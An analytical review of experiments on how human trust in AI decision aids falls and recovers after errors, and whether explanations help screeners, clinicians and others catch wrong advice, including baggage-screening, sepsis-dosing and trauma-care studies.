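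These figures apply only if the person notices every mistake. Suppose the AI is wrong on 30% of bags, but the screener notices only a third of those errors and counts the rest as successes. The screener then sees an error rate of 10%, and trust settles at 0.75, above the AI's actual accuracy of 0.70. So a person who reacts too strongly to the errors they notice can still trust the AI too much.

*A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) treats trust as a belief about what kind of system the AI is. The person updates this belief as they see evidence, and their trust rises with the probability that the AI will do what they expect. The framework separates trust from reliance, which depends on the expected value of accepting the AI's decision compared with rejecting it.

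A very simple belief of this kind is a running count of right and wrong verdicts. Suppose a screener starts as if the software had already been right once and wrong once. If its first verdict is wrong, the screener's estimate of its reliability falls from 50% to 33%. If the first error instead comes on the fourteenth bag, after 13 correct verdicts, the estimate falls only from 93% to 88%. A person who counts becomes harder to sway as evidence builds up, whereas the simple rule does not account for how much evidence lies behind the current level of trust.

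People may also fail to revise their beliefs at all. *The Belief Update Gate* separates whether new evidence changes a person's stated belief from how far that belief moves when it changes. The simple rule leaves out this inertia because it changes trust after every verdict.

The rule also seems to exaggerate the effect of repeated failures. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people each solve six puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 6.66 before any failure to 5.69 after the first, then changed little. If b is chosen to match the first drop and a stays at 0.1, the rule predicts trust of about 5.0 after the second failure and 4.5 after the third. Trust may have stayed higher partly because the robot acknowledged two of its three failures. But Tabatabaei and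 colleagues also cite an experiment by Nesset and others in which the first failure reduced trust the most.

### Justified and excessive falls in trust

Trust should fall when an AI turns out to be less reliable than a person thought. If trust is the person's estimate of how often the AI is right, we can judge the fall by comparing it with the change in the AI's actual reliability. In the simple rule, a person who reacts equally to successes and failures (a = b) ends up with trust of 1 − p, which equals the AI's reliability. For the person in the table, an increase in the error rate from 5% to 30% lowers trust by 43 points out of 100 and reliability by 25, so 18 points of the fall in trust are excessive.

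An excessive fall in trust can lead to worse decisions only if the person would do better with the AI than without it. Suppose an explanation softens the reaction to each failure, so that b is 0.05 instead of 0.3. With an AI that is wrong on 30% of bags, trust would then settle at 0.82 instead of 0.44. The next table assumes that screeners follow the AI whenever their trust in it exceeds their own accuracy, and that they cannot tell its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

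| Screener's accuracy alone | Correct decisions per 100 bags with trust at 0.44 | Correct decisions per 100 bags with trust at 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 (ignores the software) | 70 (follows it) |
| 80% | 80 (ignores the software) | 70 (follows it) |

The explanation helps the weaker screener, who had lost too much trust in the software, but harms the stronger one, who had good reason to stop following it and now makes ten more mistakes per hundred bags. If a time limit lowers a screener's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the same recovery in trust becomes useful instead of harmful.

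Both screeners could do better still if they lost trust in the software only on the kinds of bag it often gets wrong. Suppose 40 of every 100 bags contain thin metal rods, and the software is wrong on 24 of those but only 6 of the other 60. It is still wrong on 30% of bags overall. A screener who is right on 75% of both kinds gets 70 bags right by always following the software, 75 by always ignoring it, and 84 by ignoring it only on bags with rods.

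An explanation could make this possible by showing that the software keeps mistaking umbrella frames for weapons. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study of logistics professionals whose trust in an imperfect planning system grew as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them. A message that only reassured the screener about the last false alarm would not have this effect.

### Early errors, late errors and severe errors

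Experiments on the timing of errors seem to contradict each other. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors but recovered quickly. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that good performance builds trust, which makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* also reports that early errors reduce trust in an AI more than late ones.

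Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. Their 364 participants imagined either guarding a military site or protecting children from harmful images on social media. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. For most participants, the AI flagged one harmless image, a minor or severe mistake that came first, last or at a random point, while for the rest it made no mistakes. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale.

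Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

These results are easier to reconcile given when each study measured trust. Kahr and colleagues tracked trust as it fell and recovered. Freel and colleagues asked about it only once, at the end, when people who had seen an early error had seen 13 correct answers since, while those who had seen a late error had seen none. A single rating at the end cannot separate a worse reaction to late errors from a lack of time for trust to recover.

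The two rules for updating trust differ in how much the timing of an error matters. Suppose trust starts at 0.5 and the AI makes one mistake in 14 cases. Under the simple rule, trust ends at 0.83 if the mistake comes first and 0.61 if it comes last. For a person who counts right and wrong verdicts, trust ends at 0.88 either way. Freel and colleagues' participants gave average ratings of 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one, across minor and severe errors. That small gap is closer to the counting rule, although the low rating after a late, severe error shows that people don't count all errors equally.

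Freel and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that people are less forgiving in a military setting. Compared with no error, a severe error at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 in the social media setting. Only the drop in the military setting was statistically significant. With about 23 people in each group, the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance, and the setting had no significant effect in the overall analysis.

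Changes in rated trust also may not carry over to behaviour. In a student experiment reported in a conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance, trust ratings were higher after an early error than after a late one, but there was no significant difference in how much weight people gave the AI's advice. The students suspected that many participants had not noticed the errors.

First impressions can also persist despite later evidence. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), 21 of the 28 experienced participants who first saw a system's correct outputs said their trust started high and then fell, as it should have. But five participants reported falling trust in a system that was becoming more accurate.

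### When the aid is often wrong

An occasional error tests how people react to a surprise, but when errors are frequent, people have to decide how much to use an aid they know is unreliable. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied this for the US Army in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Seventeen military aviators handled four tasks at once in a simulator, including tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for any task, either on their own initiative or when a prompt appeared. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation set to 70% reliability and two at 90%.

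The aviators used the automation at similar rates in both conditions. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the simple rule gives trust of 0.44 for the less reliable system and 0.75 for the other, a large enough gap that use might be expected to differ too. The hypotheses in *Adjust for Trust* link a person's trust to their reliance in the next decision, but the aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used the automation.

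Workload predicted the aviators' behaviour better. They were more likely to follow a prompt to switch on the automation when they reported a higher workload. A person with four tasks may use an unreliable aid because doing everything by hand would be worse. Relying on the automation may have been sensible, since the aviators scored higher when they used it more.

The experiment is not strong evidence that people ignore reliability. With only 17 participants, it could have missed a moderate difference. Ranes and colleagues also lowered reliability by making the automation's control slower and less accurate, which is harder to notice than a plainly wrong verdict. The aviators may have kept using the less reliable system because they could not tell that it was less reliable.

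### Explaining an error after it happens

A trust-repair message explains something that has already gone wrong. In Webb and colleagues' firefighting game, 38 people searched a burning building with a robot and rated their trust in it nine times on a scale from 1 to 10. Halfway through, the robot declined for 30 seconds to help with a fire. It told half the players only that it was busy, and the others that it first had to help someone evacuate.

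| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, but by the end it had almost fully recovered among players who got the explanation. Webb and colleagues suggest that people may react emotionally to a refusal at first and weigh the reason for it later. If so, an explanation might do little to help a screener who has to judge the next bag four seconds later.

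The groups differed much less on a 20-item questionnaire given before and after the game. Trust fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two were nearly the same size.

The robot also had not made a mistake. It left the player waiting for a good reason, and the explanation corrected a misunderstanding, so the recovery in trust was justified. An AI that mistakes an umbrella for a weapon has made a real error, and a good explanation of that error might give the screener more reason to doubt the AI.

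Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, tested explanations that admitted fault. Forty-four students followed a virtual partner, either a human soldier or a robot, through an area with hidden explosives. After an explosion just ahead of them, the partner explained either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the risk. Each student went on two missions and heard one explanation on each.

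Before the explosion on the weak-sensor mission, students rated the partner's ability at 4.0 out of 5. The rating fell to 2.4 after the explosion and recovered only to 3.0 after the explanation. Ratings of its goodwill and honesty returned almost to their original levels. This is close to a justified change in trust, because the students had learned that their partner meant well but had a poor sensor. After the other explanation, the rating for goodwill fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7. The students reacted no differently to human and robot partners, so this experiment gives no evidence that people judge machines more harshly for the same failure. However, every group received an explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened without one.

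A vague admission may repair trust about as well as a full explanation. After a failure, the robot in Tabatabaei and colleagues' study either said nothing, apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault. When it had placed a piece wrongly or failed to pick one up, the vague apology and the named fault both led to higher trust than silence. Naming the fault did not raise trust measurably more than the vague apology, even though the robot also corrected its mistake when it named the fault. When the robot had frozen for 15 seconds, neither response made a clear difference to trust.

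Trust is harder to repair when errors keep coming. Esterwood and Robert, cited by Webb and colleagues, found that apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to fully restore trust after repeated violations. In an experiment by Nesset and others, cited by Tabatabaei and colleagues, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no response. Correia and others, cited by Freel and colleagues, found that repair attempts, including explanations, were largely ineffective after severe errors.

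### Explaining every output in advance

The explanations that XAI researchers develop, such as saliency maps and written reasons, usually appear with the AI's output, whether it is right or wrong. They must therefore affect trust before anyone knows if the output is correct. A repair message acknowledging an error is possible only after someone has found the error. For example, baggage software that flags a bag because it misidentifies an umbrella can't report that mistake at the time, because if it had identified the umbrella correctly, it would not have flagged the bag.

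The 2024 experiment by Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. Eighty-two people followed a virtual robot on a military supply mission. During training, the robot had crossed a river by a bridge. On the real mission, it turned off the planned route. It did so silently for half the participants, but gave the others regular updates, including that it had changed route because the river had dried up and a faster route was available.

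Trust fell when the robot turned without explaining why, but held steady when it explained. Just after the turn, trust was 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale in the group that got an explanation. Participants then learned that they had either arrived early or found quicksand in the riverbed and missed the delivery. Trust was 1.6 points higher after success than after failure, and it was still 0.8 points higher for the robot that had explained itself.

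The explanation was wrong for participants who reached the quicksand, because the riverbed had not fully dried out, and the detour ruined their mission. The experiment found no sign that the explanation protected trust any less when it was wrong. Participants who heard the mistaken explanation and failed did not rate the robot measurably lower than those who got no explanation and succeeded. If that trust led people to follow the next detour, the explanation would have made a second failure more likely. But participants had to follow the robot throughout, so the experiment did not measure whether they would have chosen to.

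An explanation given beforehand may also affect how closely people watch for errors. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) asked 60 people to play a video game while watching a small robot cross a map, and to press a button whenever the robot entered certain squares. Half also learned beforehand that the robot was meant to avoid those squares. Each person saw three runs of about a minute, one without an error, one with an early error and one with a late error.

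During errors, people who had the explanation concentrated more on the game in the first two runs than in the third, when the explanation no longer had a significant effect. By then, everyone had seen how the robot behaved. The explanation seems to have substituted for experience and lost its value once people had their own. This suggests that short experiments may overstate how much an explanation changes behaviour over a full shift. The trust questionnaire did not detect even the effect of the errors themselves, which was clear from how people played.

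### Isolated errors and frequent errors

Most experiments that compare explanations with no explanation test a single unwelcome event, while most that test frequent errors give no explanations.

| Experiment | What went wrong | Comparison of explanations | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Most forecasts missed the target | None | Chose the model or a human forecaster |
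| Kahr and colleagues | Occasional errors in 14 cases | None | Revised their judgements |
| Freel and colleagues | At most one error in 14 images | None | Rated trust |
| Ranes and colleagues | Automation at 70% or 90% reliability | None | Switched automation on or off |
| Tabatabaei and colleagues | Failures in three of six puzzles | After each failure | Rated trust |
| Webb and colleagues | One refusal to help | During the refusal | Rated trust |
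| Kox and colleagues (supply mission) | One change of route | At the time | Rated trust |
| Rosenthal and Carter | Errors in two of three runs | Before each run | Divided their attention |

How often an AI errs depends on what counts as one decision. Tabatabaei and colleagues' robot failed in half the puzzles but placed four pieces in each, so only one in eight placements went wrong. At a busy checkpoint, a screener whose software misjudges three bags in ten would meet an error roughly every 13 seconds, too often for any message meant to repair trust to keep up.

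Marusich and colleagues' experiment on written reasons comes closest to testing explanations with frequent, visible errors, because GPT-4o was often wrong and participants got feedback after every decision. Neutral reasons made participants rely more on both wrong and correct predictions, as would happen if explanations slowed the fall in trust without helping people tell which predictions to trust. But average reliance over 20 decisions cannot show whether the reasons raised trust from the start or softened the reaction to each mistake. Finding out would require comparing what people did immediately after an error with and without an explanation. Participants were also under no time pressure and lost no money for mistakes, so the result may not hold when people have four seconds to decide and the stakes are higher.

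## Whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice

Clinicians know what the diseases look like, so they should be better at checking an AI's reasons than people who are guessing a stranger's income. But few experiments give clinicians advice the researchers know is wrong and include a group that sees the advice without an explanation.

### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how AI predictions and explanations affected diagnoses by 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients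 without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added or took away.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
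| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, or a fifth of the harm. That could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, which counts against recent regulatory guidance that recommends explanations for this purpose. Their result rules out a full recovery but not a useful partial one, because a benefit of 7.2 points would undo nearly two thirds of the harm.

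Suppose a hospital's model is biased for some patients and behaves like the standard model for the rest. Without explanations, the model would lower clinicians' overall accuracy if the bias affected more than about 20% of patients (2.9 ÷ 14.2). With explanations, the threshold would be about 33% (4.4 ÷ 13.5). Both figures are rough, but they show that even a modest benefit from explanations could matter if biased predictions were common, and that a hospital would gain far more by finding and fixing the bias.

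Smaller studies give little reason for optimism. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment on choosing psychiatric drugs in which explanations did not protect clinicians from intentionally poor recommendations. It also cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with an AI's wrong advice about a skin problem.

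### Whether reasons make advice more persuasive

In an experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the doses an AI suggested, or the AI's doses with a list of the patient data that had influenced it most.

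The AI's suggestion alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice. When the suggestion came with an explanation, the shift was 85. For the vasopressor, the shift was the same with or without the explanation. Doctors spent about 83 seconds on a case with the explanation, barely more than the 79 they spent without it. Some doctors commented that the factors listed in the explanation did not seem physiologically plausible.

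These results show that the explanation did not make the AI more persuasive, but they don't show whether it protected clinicians from wrong advice. Doctors do not agree on the right doses for sepsis, so the researchers could not measure the shift separately for good and bad suggestions.

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) also measured how much advice influenced physicians. The study gave 32 physicians in Vienna the records of 59 critically ill patients and told them that intensive-care beds were short because of the COVID-19 pandemic. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate and then gave a final one. Physicians believed they were using two AI systems, but both gave the same estimate for a given patient, and the only difference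 was that one also showed a chart of "influential factors" as an explanation.

The median weight of advice was 0.35 without the chart and 0.31 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. These medians combine two different responses. In 30% of cases, physicians did not change their estimate at all, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway towards the computer's.

The chart was a placebo that mixed real factors with fictional ones, using values the researchers had generated at random. It is mildly reassuring that a meaningless chart did not give the advice more influence. But a faithful explanation might have had a different effect, and some physicians did question what the chart showed.

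The chart seems to have affected how physicians remembered the two systems. At least seven months after the sessions, those who could recall them rated their trust in the "explained" system at a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the other. A hospital that chose a system by asking staff which one they trusted would probably choose the one with the invented reasons.

Physicians were better at judging the software's overall influence. Those who said it had affected their decisions more had moved further towards its estimates (a correlation of 0.81). In the sepsis experiment, by contrast, doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

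Laxar and colleagues tried to create time pressure and fatigue by giving physicians four hours for 59 patients, or about four minutes per patient. The typical physician finished an hour early. Physicians got faster as they went on, from a median of 198 seconds for the first patient to 152 for the last, but their reliance on the advice did not increase.

### How doctors recognise a dangerous dose

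*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used a setting much closer to a real ward. Thirty-eight intensive-care physicians treated six simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. They chose doses, saw an AI's recommendation on a large screen and could then change the doses. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically.

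Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The share of unsafe recommendations caught rises to 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count.

The screen always showed four explanations:

- how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
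- how it expected the dose to change the patient's risk of dying
- the five measurements that had influenced it most
- the three past cases that had influenced it most

The first two mainly restate the AI's own opinion, so a physician who doubts the AI has little reason to find them convincing.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, used eye-tracking glasses to count fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, for 19 of the physicians. They fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Physicians fixated on an explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

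Physicians did not look back at the monitor or the chart more often after unsafe advice either. They seem to have recognised a dangerous dose from what they already knew about the patient and the drug. This is plausible for extreme doses, and Festor and colleagues accept that their choice of doses may overstate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice. A smaller mistake would be harder to recognise from memory, so an explanation could help more. The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped at all, because every physician saw them with every recommendation.

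### Thirty seconds to decide

Festor and colleagues let physicians take as long as they liked, but Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, put a countdown clock beside the case. Their participants were 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers from six US health systems, all trained in trauma care. Each listened to 12 reports about injured children, based on past patients. A report lasted about 90 seconds, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to choose the child's treatments. The analysis covers two of these choices, blood transfusion and brain surgery.

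In three cases, participants had no AI support. In another three, a display collected the findings as the report went on and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment at the end of the report. Each participant received 12 recommendations, three of which were wrong.

In Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, participants decided correctly 55.8% of the time without support, 56.3% with the summary of findings and 64.4% with the summary and recommendations. The difference between having no support and having both is unlikely to be chance, and participants took no longer to decide. The advantage of adding recommendations to the summary is less certain.

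The recommendations may not account for all of the gain. Some participants settled on a final answer during the report, before any recommendation appeared. Those answers were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with only a summary, though the display was identical up to that point. Part of the gap arises because people who later corrected a wrong answer are not counted in this group. The rest could be chance or a difference between the cases.

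The display explained fairly little. It listed the patient's findings, and a physician who tried an early version said this helped to "peek under the hood of the model". But it did not show how much each finding counted, and participants learned nothing about how the developers had trained or tested the system. The listed findings could not have been the true reasons for the recommendations, because the researchers had decided which recommendations would be right and wrong. Nobody saw recommendations without this explanation, so the experiment doesn't show what it added.

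It does show how experts under a time limit respond to wrong advice. Participants had made 31 correct decisions before seeing a wrong recommendation, and they kept 29 of them (an RSR of 94%). They had made 66 wrong decisions before seeing a correct recommendation, but changed only 15 to the right answer (a RAIR of 23%). Together, these figures suggest that participants were reluctant to change any answer, whatever the advice, so the RSR alone could be mistaken for excellent protection.

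Afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because it was a reason to stop and think. A surgeon found such conflicts "discomfiting".

The table shows which of the three conditions each experiment included. "Simulated" under consequences means the patients were fictional or had already been treated, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. "Absent" under errors means the researchers did not single out any advice as wrong.

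| Experiment | Clock | Consequences | Errors | Comparison with unexplained advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Absent | Simulated | Simulated | Yes |
| Nagendran and colleagues (sepsis doses on a computer) | Absent | Simulated | Absent | Yes |
| Laxar and colleagues | Simulated, but loose | Simulated | Absent | Yes, with invented reasons |
| Festor and colleagues (including the eye-tracking) | Absent | Simulated | Simulated | No |
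| Mastrianni and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | No |

### Why the results vary so much

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed how well clinicians performed. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to do worse when the AI was wrong. In two others, explanations had the desired effect of lowering clinicians' trust in the AI when its advice was wrong.

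Some of this disagreement could arise even if explanations always had the same effect. Suppose an explanation makes clinicians follow ten more recommendations in every hundred, without helping them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The result then depends on how often the AI is right.

| How often the AI is right | Decisions improved | Decisions made worse | Net change per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
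| 90% | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 7 | −4 |

Three researchers could test this explanation and find a benefit, no effect and harm respectively, even though it never protected clinicians from wrong advice. To detect the lack of protection, researchers need to report results for correct and wrong advice separately, which only 13 of the 45 studies did.

Some encouraging results come from experiments that tested only correct advice, such as the one in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024). That experiment supports using explanations to help clinicians accept good advice, but it can't show what happens when the advice is bad. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a project with 462 participants. The researchers recommend testing people and AI together on a range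 of challenging cases.

Expertise also affects whether explanations help, but not consistently. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and others in which marks on X-rays made emergency and internal medicine physicians more accurate but did not reliably help radiologists, who presumably already knew where to look. But Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which explanations of uncertain advice helped experts and not novices. Experts may need less help finding the problem but be better at judging whether an explanation makes sense.

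A newer review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The map added one correct reading in 125, which could easily be chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

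Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed ten studies and looked at trust instead of performance. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in five studies, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two, depending on the explanation. One study had only two physicians. In another, by Mohammad Naiseh and others, 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. Participants also tended to skip long or repetitive explanations.

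These reviews contain very little evidence about clinicians working under pressure. Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance. One of the 45 tested time restrictions, which made diagnoses worse only when clinicians worked without AI. This is consistent with the experiment in which a countdown harmed pathologists' estimates less when they had an AI's help.

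### When clinicians want reasons

Despite these results, clinicians keep asking for explanations. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV care providers in South Carolina who had tried a prototype. It showed a patient's risk of treatment failure and used LIME to highlight the factors behind it. One provider said, "If my feeling does not agree with the AI generator, I might click", but saw little need for an explanation if the two agreed.

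In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) report something similar from interviews with 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia. They valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases, and senior staff wanted them mainly when the AI's output differed from what they expected. Half of the interviewees asked for explanations that were simple, short and optional.

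Opening an explanation only after disagreeing with the AI is a sensible way to save time. It can protect a clinician who is right when the AI is wrong, because the disagreement prompts them to check. It does not help when both make the same mistake, which the trauma experiment suggests is common. In 34 decisions in that experiment, participants saw a wrong recommendation and gave a wrong final answer. In 26 of those, they had chosen that answer before seeing the recommendation, so they had no disagreement to prompt them to open an explanation.

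Clinicians also want explanations for purposes other than catching errors. One of the HIV clinicians said that if transport problems accounted for half of a patient's risk, the clinic could work on those first. However, LIME's weights do not show whether changing a factor would help the patient, so arranging transport might not lower the risk.

Clinicians may take an alert seriously even when its explanation is poor. Rahman and colleagues showed their interviewees alerts about patients whose condition was about to get worse. Most interviewees did not mind that two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was accurate. One nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". That is reasonable when a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary visit to the bedside. But it also means that an odd explanation would not lead this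 nurse to dismiss a false alarm. All the alerts in the interviews were correct, so the study does not show how clinicians would respond to an explanation for a wrong one.

Some clinicians want to know about the system as a whole. When Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians before designing their display, only three thought it should describe how the model was developed, and only three wanted performance details. Yet in the experiment, some participants ignored the recommendations because they did not know how the system had been trained. A surgical resident worried about going against the AI in a real emergency with "no idea how accurate it is". Others feared legal consequences if they overruled it. A hospital could tell its staff about the system's accuracy and their legal position in advance, which, unlike explaining each recommendation, would take no time during an emergency.

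## The baggage-screening experiment and what it left untested

In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to test explanations under high stakes, time pressure and visible errors together, using a simulated baggage-screening task. They note that very few studies had examined explanations in high-stakes, time-sensitive work, and that researchers knew little about how explanations affect trust once people notice an AI's errors. Their experiment gives useful evidence about explanations and obvious errors, but very little about time pressure or stakes.

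### How the experiment worked

Wang and colleagues recruited 281 US adults online and asked them to look for guns, knives, hammers, wrenches, pliers and scissors in 39 X-ray images of bags. For each bag, participants saw the AI's verdict, said whether they agreed and decided whether to open the bag. Opening it revealed every prohibited item inside but delayed the next bag by 10 seconds. Participants who left it closed either accepted the AI's verdict or gave their own, and did not find out whether that answer was correct.

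The AI was right on the first 12 bags, wrong on the next three and right on the last 24. The researchers chose easy images for the three errors so that a novice could spot them. In a pilot study with 60 people, three errors in a row had lowered agreement with the AI more than a single error had.

Each participant belonged to one of 14 groups of about 20 people. Twelve groups covered every combination of two kinds of explanation, two kinds of error and three ways of delivering the explanation. The other two groups saw no explanations, and each encountered one kind of error.

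| What differed between groups | Versions |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Saliency map, two similar objects from the AI's training images, or none |
| The AI's three errors | All false alarms or all misses |
| When the explanation appeared | With every verdict, on request, or only with hard images |

Participants earned $8 plus 15 cents for each correct answer. A clock counted down 30 minutes for the whole set of bags, and participants did not know how many bags there were. They filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire before the first bag and after the last.

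Wang and colleagues excluded one person who had agreed with all three wrong verdicts, which left 280. They took the agreement as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding, but accepting wrong advice is also one of the behaviours the experiment was meant to measure. Removing one person hardly changes the averages, though the fact that nobody else accepted all three wrong verdicts suggests that the errors were very easy to spot.

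### Agreement during and after the errors

Wang and colleagues report most results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 95% chance means odds of 19. The 121 people in this comparison saw either an explanation with every verdict or no explanations. Compared with the period when the AI made errors, their odds of agreeing with it were 73 times as high before that period and 87 times as high after it. If 95% of people agreed before the errors, for example, a ratio of 73 would mean about 21% agreed during them.

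People who ignored the AI completely would produce the same fall and rise in agreement. In the pilot study, people working without AI were right on 91.3% of bags. If such people judged every bag for themselves, they would agree with about 91.3% of the AI's correct verdicts and 8.7% of its wrong ones, an odds ratio of about 110. The fall in agreement therefore shows that participants noticed the AI's errors, but not that they trusted it less. The later rise doesn't show that trust recovered either, because participants could see that the AI was right again.

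A loss of trust should make people doubt the AI's next correct verdicts. Among participants who saw explanations, agreement with the AI was about the same before and after the errors, so any such doubt was small or brief. People who could request explanations did so less often after the errors (odds ratio 0.43). Wang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect lower trust, but people may also have become bored or learned what the explanations looked like. Requests are also a poor measure of trust because the researchers interpret them as a sign of falling trust when the AI is doing well and of recovering trust when it is doing badly.

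### Similar examples and saliency maps

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation in 232 people, leaving out eight who had not requested explanations both before and after the errors. During the errors, the odds of agreeing with the AI were 0.30 times as high with saliency maps as with similar examples (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.56). If 20% of people accepted a wrong verdict with similar examples, about 7% would do so with saliency maps. Participants' own answers were also less accurate with similar examples than with saliency maps during the errors (odds ratio 0.26), but not before or after them.

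This may be because both examples came from the category the AI had named. If the AI mistook an umbrella frame for a knife, the screener would see two real knives and no umbrellas. Those pictures would show what a knife looks like, but not what else the object could be. A saliency map would colour the frame itself, which the screener could then examine. Wang and colleagues note that examples had helped people in earlier experiments that drew them from several categories. Their result is therefore a warning about this way of choosing examples, and others may work better.

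Few participants saw a picture explaining a wrong verdict. When the AI found nothing in a bag, the explanation was a sentence saying it had found nothing like a prohibited item, so participants whose AI made misses saw no map or examples with those errors. Participants who got explanations only with hard images saw none either, because all three errors were on easy images. Only the other four groups, about 80 people in total, could have seen a picture with an error, and half of them had to request the explanation. The comparison pooled all 232 participants. The difference may partly reflect explanations that people had seen earlier with correct verdicts. If it came entirely from the 80, the pictures had a larger effect than the pooled figure suggests.

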